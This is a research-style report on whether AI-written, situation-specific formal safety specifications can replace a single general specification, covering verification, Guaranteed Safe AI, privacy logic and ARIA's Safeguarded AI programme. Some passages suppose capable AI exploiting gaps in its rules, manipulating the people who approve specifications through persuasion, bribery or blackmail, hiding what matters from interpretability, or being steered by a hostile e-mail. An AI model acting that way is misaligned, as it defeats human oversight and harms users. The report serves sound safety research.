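# Can AI write a fresh formal safety specification for each situation instead of relying on one general specification?

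## Safety specifications and what it means to rewrite them for each situation

A formal specification is a statement in a mathematical language of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers write such statements for robots, drones and medical-device software, then use software to prove that a design meets them. Some AI researchers want to extend the practice to AI systems that act with little supervision across many kinds of task. Researchers disagree about how to write the specifications for such systems. Some are looking for a general specification, a single formal specification that holds in every situation the system may face. Others would leave the safety intention (what people want the system to avoid) in ordinary language and have an AI model turn it into a new formal specification, called a local specification, for each situation.

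### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that proves or refutes that a system meets a formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes proof from two weaker ways of using a specification. Tests compare a program with its specification on finitely many inputs. Run-time checks compare them during each execution, so they catch a fault only when something triggers it. A proof covers all possible inputs.

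A specification for a program that sorts a list only has to cover its inputs and outputs. Specifying an AI system that gives advice or sends messages is harder, because the harm lies in what its output causes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A proof then has the form "if the world behaves as the model describes, the system meets the specification", so confidence in the real system depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A proof over $n$ steps then supports a confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the real system complies. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

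The specification can also be wrong, and no proof will reveal it. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that has to sort a list. The formal specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no items out of order, so the verifier approves it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The verifier cannot add that requirement because it is given the formal specification but not the English request.

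Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it even when the two lists share elements. An automated test exposed the gap. If experts can miss this in a specification two lines long, they can presumably miss it in one about privacy or harm.

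### "Safety" as a technical term

Verification researchers use the word "safety" more narrowly than other people do. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ goes irreparably wrong at some finite point:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

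Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any way of continuing it. Once the bad thing has happened, no continuation can undo it, so a finite record of behaviour is always enough to show a violation. A monitor that reads the record step by step can flag the violation when it occurs.

A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happen. An example is "The assistant answers every message eventually." Three years of silence do not violate this property, since the answer may still come. Adding a two-day deadline makes it a safety property, because a violation is certain once two days pass without an answer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

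Neither meaning of "safety" includes the other. Serving requests in the order they arrive is formally a safety property, though breaking it may hurt nobody. An assistant that never passes on an emergency call does harm, but a rule that it must eventually pass on such calls is not formally a safety property, because without a deadline there is no moment when the assistant has broken it. Dalrymple and colleagues say they use the word broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and the term "safety specification" has that broad sense too.

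### An e-mail assistant

Take an AI assistant that reads a user's e-mail and writes and sends replies. The safety intention is that it should not share private information with people who should not have it. A first formal version can borrow its vocabulary from Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, who describe a logic for privacy policies and the formalization of two US privacy laws, one on health data and one on financial data:

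$$\forall r,m,q,t,\tau:\; \mathrm{send}(\mathrm{assistant},r,m,\tau)\wedge\mathrm{tagged}(m,q,t)\wedge\mathrm{private}(t)\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{inrole}(r,\mathrm{contact},\tau)$$

In words, if the assistant sends recipient $r$ a message $m$ at time $\tau$, and the message carries information of a private type $t$ about a person $q$, then $r$ must be one of the user's contacts at that time. This is also a safety property in the technical sense, because each violation is a single message sent at one moment. A filter on outgoing mail could enforce it.

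The formula gives the wrong verdict in at least two ordinary situations. The first comes from *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user who is interviewing for a new job asks an assistant to request time off, and the assistant tells the user's supervisor that the time is for a second-round interview. The supervisor is presumably a contact, so the formula permits the message. In the second, the user has ordered a parcel and the courier needs a postal address. The courier is not a contact, so the formula blocks a message the user wants to send.

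Adding couriers to the contact list does not fix much. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that a postal address may be appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request, and one company may handle both. This observation rests on the theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information within a social setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) sorts requests for private information into four types and finds sharing appropriate in only one, where the context calls for the information and the recipient's role entitles them to it. Any list of approved people can get one of the other three types wrong, because the asker could legitimately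 receive the information in another context but not in this one.

A better formula would mention purpose. Datta and colleagues write one for health records, under which a hospital may send a record only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. But they leave the predicate for purpose "uninterpreted". A roles database can show whether the recipient is the patient's doctor, but only a human expert can decide whether a message serves treatment. The improved formula is closer to the intention because it leaves this hard judgement undefined.

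### Three things called "general"

People who ask for a general specification may have any of three things in mind, and the dispute looks different for each.

The most demanding kind of general specification is a single formula that covers all situations, with nothing left to fill in for each one. The contacts formula is a crude attempt at this. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a safety specification from 0 to 7, and level 7, the highest, is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts.

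A formula with parameters fixes less in advance. "Send information of type $t$ only to a recipient in role $R$, for purpose $u$" is the same text everywhere, and something outside the formula supplies $R$ and $u$ each time. This is still a general specification, but it is close to a local one. If an AI model supplies the parameters for each situation, it is already doing part of what people who want AI to write local specifications would have it do. The two sides still disagree about whether people can fix the list of parameters in advance.

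The third is a minimum: a small fixed set of base rules that every local specification must respect. Dalrymple and colleagues have something similar in their example of a self-driving car, which satisfies a full specification in the scenarios its designers described and keeps to a smaller core specification outside them. The privacy logic of Datta and colleagues shows how a minimum can combine with other rules. They sort the clauses of a privacy law into positive norms $\varphi^+$, which permit a disclosure, and negative norms $\varphi^-$, which restrict it. A disclosure complies if

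$$(\varphi^+_1\vee\dots\vee\varphi^+_n)\wedge(\varphi^-_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi^-_m)$$

so one applicable permission is enough, while every applicable restriction must hold. For the e-mail assistant, local specifications could supply the permissions, and a base rule such as "never send a password" could stand among the restrictions. Somebody can want base rules and still reject the idea of a complete general specification.

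### Autoformalization and faithfulness

Autoformalization is translation by AI from ordinary language into a formal language. The term comes from mathematics, where it meant turning textbook proofs into a form that a proof checker accepts. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 papers and found that researchers in logic, planning and knowledge representation were doing much the same thing, often under other names. Their definition covers all of this work and requires the formal expression to match the informal one in meaning, according to a stated criterion. Lahiri uses "autoformalization" only for the translation of complete texts, and "intent formalization" when the request is incomplete. A one-sentence safety intention is incomplete, but this report uses "autoformalization" for both cases because the broader usage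 is now common and convenient. It calls the AI model that does the translating the "translator".

A formal specification is faithful if it means what the safety intention means. Passing a syntax check is not enough, as Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, stress. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, make the idea exact. Let $[\![\psi]\!]$ be the set of behaviours that a formula $\psi$ admits, and $[\![\eta]\!]$ the set that the user had in mind when writing the text $\eta$. The formula is correct if the two sets are equal. It is too permissive if it admits something unintended, and too strict if it excludes something intended. The contacts formula manages to be both: it admits the message about the interview and excludes the one to the courier. (The usual technical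 terms are treacherous. Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" when it admits nothing unintended. Lahiri uses "complete" for roughly that, and "sound" for a specification that rejects nothing valid.)

No program can test whether the two sets are equal, because only the user knows $[\![\eta]\!]$. Methods for catching unfaithful translations must therefore use a computable substitute, which Mensfelt and colleagues call a validation criterion.

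Sometimes the user has not settled the meaning either. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4, with both copies of the repeated number removed. A formula has to encode one of these readings. It also depends on definitions outside itself. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that any translation into first-order logic is relative to a vocabulary, the intended meanings of its words and a background theory. In the e-mail case, much depends on what counts as "private", which the formula does not define.

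### The proposal, step by step

Put together, the proposal to write specifications afresh runs as follows:

1. A person states the safety intention in ordinary language.
2. The person, or software around the AI system, describes the situation: the task, the people involved, the data and tools within reach.
3. The translator turns intention and description into a local specification.
4. A person or another program checks whether the local specification is faithful, and whether it respects any base rules.
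5. A filter blocks every action that breaks the local specification, or a verifier proves beforehand that the system's plan satisfies it, relative to a world model.

The most ambitious related proposal is Sahil's "live theory", in which researchers would share informal insights and AI would produce a suitable formalism for each use. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have built a prototype of a much more modest version, Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each request. Their paper, *Contextual Agent Security*, argues that fixed rules restrict too much in some contexts and allow too much in others. In their example, a user named Alice asks an assistant to answer urgent work e-mail. The policy lets the assistant send mail only as Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason in English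 that a person can audit, and an ordinary deterministic program checks every proposed command against the policy. The model writes the policy using only information the developer has chosen to trust, so a hostile e-mail in the inbox cannot change the rules.

Alice's policy fits its task far better than a contact list would, but it places no condition on the body of a message. It would allow a reply to her supervisor that mentioned a job interview, as long as the subject line contained the right word. Tsai and Bagdasarian did not design the policy around the privacy intention, so this isn't a failure by their standards. It does show that a specification written for one situation can still fail to capture the user's intention.

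### What "substitute for" would require

Local specifications could easily be useful alongside a general one. To replace it, they would have to provide the assurance it was meant to give, covering everything the system may encounter.

With a general specification $G$, the claim to prove is that the system satisfies $G$ in every situation the world model covers. With a translator, the claim is that in every situation the local specification is faithful and the system satisfies it. The translator now has to be right in every situation, as the general formula did before, but a verifier can establish only that the system satisfies the local specification. Support for the specification's faithfulness has to come from testing the translator, from checking its output case by case, or from a person who looks at the concrete rule and recognises it as right. Recognising a concrete rule as right may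 well be easier than judging an abstract formula for all cases, and much of the proposal's appeal rests on the hope that it is.

Substitution has other requirements too. The system must detect when the situation changes, since a conversation with a courier can turn into a product-support request from one message to the next. The separate guarantees must together protect the whole conversation, because two harmless messages can jointly disclose something that neither discloses alone. And the assistant must not be able to influence the translator that writes its rules. Keeping a set of base rules limits the harm if any of these requirements isn't met, since a bad translation could then lead to a lost parcel or an awkward disclosure without breaking the base rules. But people would still have to write those base rules correctly, as a single set that works in every situation.

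## The case for one general specification

Researchers who want to fix a safety specification in advance mostly have in mind AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Such a system will meet situations its designers never imagined, and it may find every gap in its rules. If its safety depends on someone judging each new case correctly, it is limited by that judge's competence. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof avoids this weakness. Even a superintelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation, whoever wrote it. Both later worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on a framework for such proofs, called Guaranteed Safe AI.

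### Guaranteed Safe AI

The framework combines a specification, a world model and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the AI system by its policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations and actions. The world model $m$ describes what may follow from each action. Modellers may not know the exact odds, so $m$ can contain a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The specification $\psi$ turns a policy and a world model into a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that score:

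$$\psi(\pi,m)\in[0,1],\qquad V_\psi(\pi,m)\subseteq[0,1]$$

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies within a permissible range.

For the e-mail assistant, $\psi$ might be the highest probability, over everything the world model allows, that a private fact reaches the wrong person within a month. Suppose the assistant sends one sensitive message a month, and the modellers know only that recipients forward such messages between 1% and 3% of the time. If every forwarded copy reaches the wrong person, $\psi$ is 3%. The verifier may be unable to compute $\psi$ exactly and may prove only that it is at most 4%. The assistant then passes if people have agreed to tolerate a 5% risk, but fails if they have agreed to tolerate only 2%, even if the true rate is 1%.

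Dalrymple and colleagues add two conditions. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can't be exact. The specification should express levels of risk that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation. The second condition favours a general specification, because the public can't deliberate over every e-mail an assistant answers.

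### Where the specification comes from

The group ranks eight ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column illustrates the group's levels using the e-mail assistant.

| Level | How people obtain the specification | For the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They use none | The assistant relies on its training |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system's safety | People rate a sample of its replies |
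| 2 | They write it in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it | A model reads "don't leak private information" and rules on each message |
| 3 | They write formal rules by hand for a few tractable properties | The contacts formula |
| 4 | They write logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying some concepts | The contacts formula, with a trained classifier deciding what is "private" |
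| 5 | AI synthesizes the parts, and humans audit all of them | AI drafts a rule for each type of information, and lawyers check every rule |
| 6 | They write formal rules by hand for comprehensive properties | A full formal theory of appropriate disclosure |
| 7 | They encode everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same theory, extended to every other human concern |

The ranking has no level for a formal specification that AI writes and nobody audits. If people check every local specification, writing them afresh belongs at level 5, which is fairly high. Without that check, it is closer to level 2, because safety again depends on how a black-box system interprets a sentence. A formula is easier to enforce, but it is not more likely to be faithful.

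Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right specification "depends on the application domain and context", and they don't ask everyone to reach level 7. Their eight worked examples are all tied to a domain. A system that translates code between programming languages must produce an equivalent program without certain classes of security flaw. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA must reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Other specifications are much vaguer. The one for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for a climate system includes the health of the ecosystem.

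Supporters of a general specification usually want one per application, which stays the same for every case within it. The DNA screener, for example, applies the same standard to every order. For general-purpose assistants, though, they think the specification may have to rely on a broad definition of harm. This is where they disagree most with people who prefer local specifications. Even an e-mail assistant, which looks like a single application, handles messages that can touch on anything in the user's life.

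### Proof against a cleverer system

Tegmark and Omohundro divide building a safe system into four steps: discovering the algorithms it needs, specifying what its code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They expect AI to do most of this, but they want humans to keep the specification step, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. Hardware would then run only programs with a valid proof.

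This division of labour works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People therefore have to understand only the checker and the specification, not the AI system or its proof. They can study a fixed specification for years before relying on it, but if a translator rewrites it for each situation, they have to understand a new one every time.

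They also claim that provable safety is the only path to guaranteed control of AI at or above human level. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

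For a finite system with a complete description, one could in principle check every reachable state and get either a proof that the system meets its specification or a counterexample. In practice, the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. A more serious problem is that an AI could do harm in a way the specification permits. The theorem is a reason to want proofs once a good specification exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can write such a specification.

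Tegmark and Omohundro also propose layers of specifications, with general rules constraining specific ones, rather than one formula for everything. Each sensitive device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer, would have a "provable contract", a specification that secure hardware checks before the device acts. "Meta-contracts" would restrict how anyone could create or change these contracts. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

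### Situations nobody foresaw

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical results about goal-directed systems in general, including ones nobody has built yet. Researchers in this field defend generality by arguing that a guarantee is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before, because in familiar ones people can test the system and correct it.

Dalrymple and colleagues think unfamiliar situations are certain to arise, partly because powerful AI will create them. In their example, an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the estimate may no longer hold. A world model's assumptions are explicit, so engineers can at least check whether they are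 still true.

With local specifications, someone or something has to notice that the situation is new, describe it correctly and write a suitable rule. Suppose an AI agent that claims to work for a bank asks the e-mail assistant for the user's payslips. A fixed rule that payslips go only to the user's accountant applies at once, even if its author had never heard of AI agents. It might block a legitimate request, but that would be a cautious mistake. A translator writing a new rule would first have to decide whether this is an ordinary loan application or something else, and could decide wrongly.

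Human approval of each new rule may not protect against a very capable system. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they worry that this could happen to the personnel who control nuclear weapons. Someone who approves hundreds of local specifications a day would be a much easier target. A specification that people settled before the system existed avoids this problem, as long as it is hard to amend.

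Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this argument. A general specification may apply in an unforeseen situation, but the proof that the system meets it holds only if the world model covers that situation too. They mention specifications that hold in all possible worlds and so need no world model, but this is the most ambitious level on their scale of world models. For ordinary use, they recommend a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a trustworthy backup. The backup can't always switch the system off immediately, since a car on a motorway has to reach somewhere safe first, so it keeps the car to its core specification under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Unforeseen situations are therefore a better argument for a few robust base rules than for a complete specification, because a longer and more detailed specification needs a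 more detailed world model, which is more likely to fail in a new situation.

### Inspection and reuse

The other benefits depend on the specification staying the same across situations. Dalrymple and colleagues think it would make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outside observers could examine a concrete specification and dispute its assumptions. They also expect it to help parties that don't trust each other. Several nuclear treaties were possible partly because each side could verify what the other was doing, and a proof could provide similar verification for AI. But the proof would only help if the parties had agreed on the specification it shows the AI meets. If a translator rewrites the specification for each situation, they would have to trust the translator, which is a much bigger concession.

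The main reason to reuse a specification is cost. A developer who relies on extensive testing presumably has to pay for it again with every new system, and so has a reason to test less thoroughly. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once satisfactory specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking another system against them could be much cheaper.

The same reasoning applies to human inspection. Suppose experts need 10,000 hours to examine a general specification, and a user needs six minutes to examine each local one. The general specification takes less time overall once there are more than 100,000 situations, and an assistant with a million users could pass that number in a day. This assumes that people read the local specifications. If an AI judge reads them instead, people spend much less time on inspection but have to trust the judge.

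Tegmark and Omohundro add a legal use for a general specification. They compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a medicine. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, and hardware would enforce them by rejecting any code without a proof of compliance. A law can refer to a published specification much as it refers to a building code. It could instead require companies to use a particular translator, but then nobody could tell in advance from reading the law exactly what it prohibits.

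A verifier can prove that a system meets a local specification for every input within its task, so proof over all inputs, another benefit people claim for formal specifications, doesn't require a general one. A general specification also covers the transition between tasks, which local guarantees cover only if they can be combined.

### Defining harm

The obvious difficulty is that harm has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Even with perfect information, people would disagree about borderline cases.

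Replacing harm with a proxy that is easier to measure is risky, because the proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The more capable the system, the more accurate the specification has to be. This weakens the case for settling on a general specification in advance, because the systems that most need one are also best able to exploit its errors.

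The group does offer a starting point for a definition, based on causal models. Let $u$ be a measure of how good an outcome is, from 0 to 1, and let $d$ be the default utility, the level that people would normally expect in the circumstances. Suppose an action led to outcome $o$, and some alternative action would have led to $o'$ instead. The action caused harm if

$$u(o)<d\quad\text{and}\quad u(o)<u(o')$$

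In the interview example, the supervisor learns that the user is looking for another job. Suppose this outcome has a utility of 0.2, the default has a utility of 0.6, and the utility would also have been 0.6 if the assistant had mentioned only a personal appointment. Both conditions hold, so the message caused harm.

The courier example is less straightforward because the answer depends on $d$. Suppose the assistant withholds the address and the parcel doesn't arrive, which gives a utility of 0.5. Sharing the address would have given 0.8. If people normally expect parcels to arrive, $d$ is 0.8 and the refusal caused harm. If they see the assistant as a convenience that owes the user nothing, $d$ might be 0.5, and then the refusal caused no harm. The same formula covers both cases because it leaves the contextual judgement to $d$, which somebody has to supply. Dalrymple and colleagues say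 that $d$ depends on the context, and they admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Proponents also suggest that engineers use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that less depends on any one definition. Engineers could choose conservative rules that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. They could also learn specifications from human behaviour, although the data often fit many different preferences and the learned model is hard to interpret. AI could help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them, and producing examples on which two candidates disagree. Finally, proponents point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers another method of training AI, but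 it is less effective against critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubt that the guarantees are achievable.

Tegmark and Omohundro take a more practical approach and start with properties that are easy to specify, for example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This property is useful to prove and requires no theory of harm, but a computer that lets in a thief with a stolen password still satisfies it. Starting there also postpones the question of how to specify safety for a general-purpose assistant.

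### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that tries to put much of this into practice, with a budget of £59 million according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann, another member of the Guaranteed Safe AI group, has since succeeded him as director.

The programme's plans have changed a good deal as AI has improved. ARIA had intended to fund a team to train specialized AI to write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled this because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went towards tools that those models could use. The programme originally also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper"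 that verifies its outputs. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that international agreement on this is now less likely to come in time, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Ammann expects AI to take over most of the search for proofs, so that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds research on how people and AI can write specifications together, moving back and forth between informal intentions and formal statements. The software company HASH leads this part of the programme, and HASH's *Safeguarded AI* says that it covers auditing specifications as well as writing them. Ammann also wants ways for people affected by a specification to deliberate about acceptable risks, and ways to keep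 proofs trustworthy when one organization passes them to another. Both aims assume that a specification lasts long enough for several groups to examine it.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. None of them attempts a general theory of safety. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out an eight-week cycle. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a declared specification. An independent red team then spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The cycle includes a red team because proving that a component meets its specification can't show that the specification is incomplete or that the threat model omits a real attack. ARIA also relies on operators of critical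 infrastructure, whose practical knowledge it considers essential for getting specifications right.

The call's outlook on proofs is much more optimistic. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. By contrast, in a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models were given formal specifications and had to write programs, along with proofs that the programs met the specifications. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since, but the benchmark didn't test whether AI can write faithful specifications, because it supplied them.

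ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checker will reject a bad proof whatever produced it, but no comparable checker exists for a specification that leaves out an important case. Ammann says it is an open question how much AI can help, since that still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. For now, the programme's approach is to keep people responsible for auditing specifications and to build tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

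## The case for a fresh formalization in each situation

The Safeguarded AI programme expects people to audit a formal specification and then rely on it for some time. Sahil, a conceptual AI safety researcher, began live theory so that people could instead share an informal insight that AI formalizes afresh for each use. In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, Farr, Prasad and colleagues (2025) from the research group Groundless build an argument about AI risk on this idea. They credit Sahil with the original ideas.

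### Theory-prompts and application-prompts

An expert writes a theory-prompt, which conveys an insight in any suitable mix of ordinary language, mathematics and examples. Someone who wants to use the insight writes an application-prompt describing their case. An AI model then turns the two prompts into definitions and equations for that case. Sahil's example is power, a notion that several disciplines use. Theorists would write down the intuitions behind the word instead of looking for one equation that fits every discipline, and AI would produce a formalism for each discipline within milliseconds.

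Ordinary theories generalize through variables. Let $F(\theta)$ be a formula with parameters $\theta$. To apply it to a case $A$, a user supplies the values $\theta_A$ and leaves the rest of the formula alone. In live theory, an AI model $R$ takes the theory-prompt $T$ and the application-prompt $A$ and returns a whole formula:

$$F(\theta_A)\quad\text{becomes}\quad F_A=R(T,A)$$

The formulas for two cases may have different variables and a different structure, so that no choice of parameters turns one into the other.

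The group explains the difference with the example of e-mailing people invited to a conference. The organizer can write a template that begins "Dear {FirstName}" and have software fill in each guest's details. Or the organizer can describe what the e-mail should achieve, collect some facts about each guest, and have a language model write a separate e-mail to each one. One e-mail might mention a guest's recent paper, and another might explain how to reach the venue by wheelchair. With this second method, the organizer doesn't have to work out what all the e-mails have in common.

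Similarly, in the e-mail assistant example, a courier should presumably keep the user's address only until the parcel arrives, but a rule whose only parameters are information type, role and purpose cannot include an expiry date. A translator could add one for deliveries and leave it out for medical records, even if nobody had foreseen the need. If live theory works, this is its main advantage over a list of parameters.

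In a trivial sense, $R$ is still one general theory with $A$ as its parameter, but people can't proofread an AI model as they would a template. The organizer has to either read all 300 letters or trust the model. Guests will probably point out mistakes in their letters, but people may not notice a clause missing from a safety rule until it has caused harm.

### Too much context or too little

Farr and colleagues arrive at live theory through a criticism of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. They think this approach assumes that the structure of networks will stay much the same as AI becomes more capable, and that researchers will still be able to use this structure to predict what the networks do. A researcher who studies a network's weights takes its architecture for granted, and the architecture depends on an operating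 system and hardware. They call each of these layers a "substrate".

They describe four ways these bets could fail. Developers might give an unchanged model new tools that unlock hidden abilities. Researchers might discover a better architecture that nobody yet knows how to interpret. AI doing AI research might produce new architectures faster than people can follow, or an AI system might modify itself. In the worst cases, a model rearranges its internal representations so that human scrutiny misses what matters, or many AI systems that are each safe on their own cause harm together.

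Farr and colleagues say that a safety technique has too much context if it depends on one architecture. Agent foundations has the opposite problem. Its abstractions may still apply when the architecture changes, but applying them to a real system takes a lot of human work. Farr and colleagues blame this dilemma on researchers using formal objects to pass ideas to one another. They expect better tools to remove it, because they don't think it is inherent in the subject.

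### The argument for cheap adaptation

When a reader asked for the core argument, Sahil replied with a list of claims about AI and about theories. Together with the MoSSAIC posts, they amount to the following:

1. A general theory keeps only what its cases share, so it drops details that matter in practice.
2. Experts then have to restore those details for each application, which is slow.
3. AI will soon make this work cheap, fast and reliable.
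4. Insights can therefore spread without one shared formula.

The group supports the first premise with an example from computer science. Textbooks describe an algorithm by how its running time grows with input size. By this measure, the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort are equally good because both take on the order of $n\log n$ steps. But on a real computer, reading from the cache can be about 300 times faster than reading from main memory, and quicksort often makes better use of the cache.

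The textbook analysis does omit something important here. But computer scientists have also put much of it back by adding parameters. Suppose the fast memory holds $M$ items and the machine moves $B$ items at a time. Sorting $n$ items then takes on the order of

$$\frac{n}{B}\log_{M/B}\frac{n}{B}$$

transfers. This is again one formula for many machines, and an engineer only has to supply $M$ and $B$. When a general theory drops a detail, the remedy may simply be a better general theory.

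*Live Governance*, an essay that extends live theory to law, gives more disturbing examples from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In the nineteenth century, German governments replaced old forests with uniform plantations that were easier to manage and tax. Timber yields rose at first, but the forests later began to die. Soviet planners imposed one model of industrial farming on millions of peasants and ignored what the peasants knew about local soils and crops. The resulting famine killed between 3 and 20 million people. These cases are good evidence that a simplified model can do great damage, at least when a government can force it on people who know better. Rules tailored by AI could do the same kind of damage if the people living under them had no way to object.

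The second premise is easier to accept. Engineers had to rewrite many algorithms before graphics processors could run them efficiently, and this work has become a specialty.

The third premise matters most for safety. Sahil expects the cost, delay and error rate of AI to keep falling until producing a formalism is as routine as setting $x=5$ in an equation. Low cost and short delay are enough to make the method popular, but a safety rule also needs a low error rate. An engineer who asks AI to adapt an algorithm to a new processor can run the old and new versions and compare their outputs and speed, but no such test exists for a new definition of harm.

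Without a quick test, most of the speedup disappears. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to adapt a theory to a new case. AI does it in a minute, but the expert then needs 10 hours to check the result. The whole process is about four times faster, which is useful, but producing a formalism is still far from effortless. To get the larger speedup, people would have to skip the check or hand it to another AI model.

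If all three premises hold, the conclusion is plausible for insights, but extending it to guarantees requires a further argument. A proof that a system satisfies $F_A$ doesn't establish whether it satisfies $F_B$ unless someone can show how the two formulas are related, and live theory, by design, doesn't require a fixed rule relating them.

### One insight in several models

The group's best-developed example of an idea that no single formalism captures comes from economics. In *Inflation is Conflict*, Lorenzoni and Werning (2023) argue that the most immediate cause of inflation is disagreement over relative prices. In the group's view, this is one intuition, and they worked out its implications in several formal models.

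The first of these models is deliberately unrealistic. Two people barter apples for bananas, with no money, credit or production. They take turns to set a price, and each price lasts for two periods. Each wants their own fruit to be expensive relative to the other's, so each sets a higher price when their turn comes. Neither gains a lasting advantage, but prices keep rising. In a simple version, each new price is $p^*$ times the one the other person set a period earlier, where

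$$p^*=\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}\right)^{\varepsilon/(2\varepsilon-1)}$$

and $\varepsilon$ measures how sharply buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. With $\varepsilon=5$, prices rise by about 13% per period, although the economy contains no money at all.

The other half of the paper covers wages and prices together. Firms reset their prices at rate $\lambda_p$ and workers reset their wages at rate $\lambda_w$. Let $f$ be the real wage that firms aim for and $g$ the one that workers aim for, both in logarithms. Price inflation and wage inflation then share a component due to conflict:

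$$\Pi^C=\frac{\lambda_p\lambda_w}{\lambda_p+\lambda_w}\,(g-f)$$

If firms and workers each reset once a year on average, and workers want a real wage 4% above the one firms want to pay, conflict adds 2 percentage points to both annual price inflation and annual wage inflation. The rest of inflation in this framework comes from adjustments in the real wage and averages zero over long periods.

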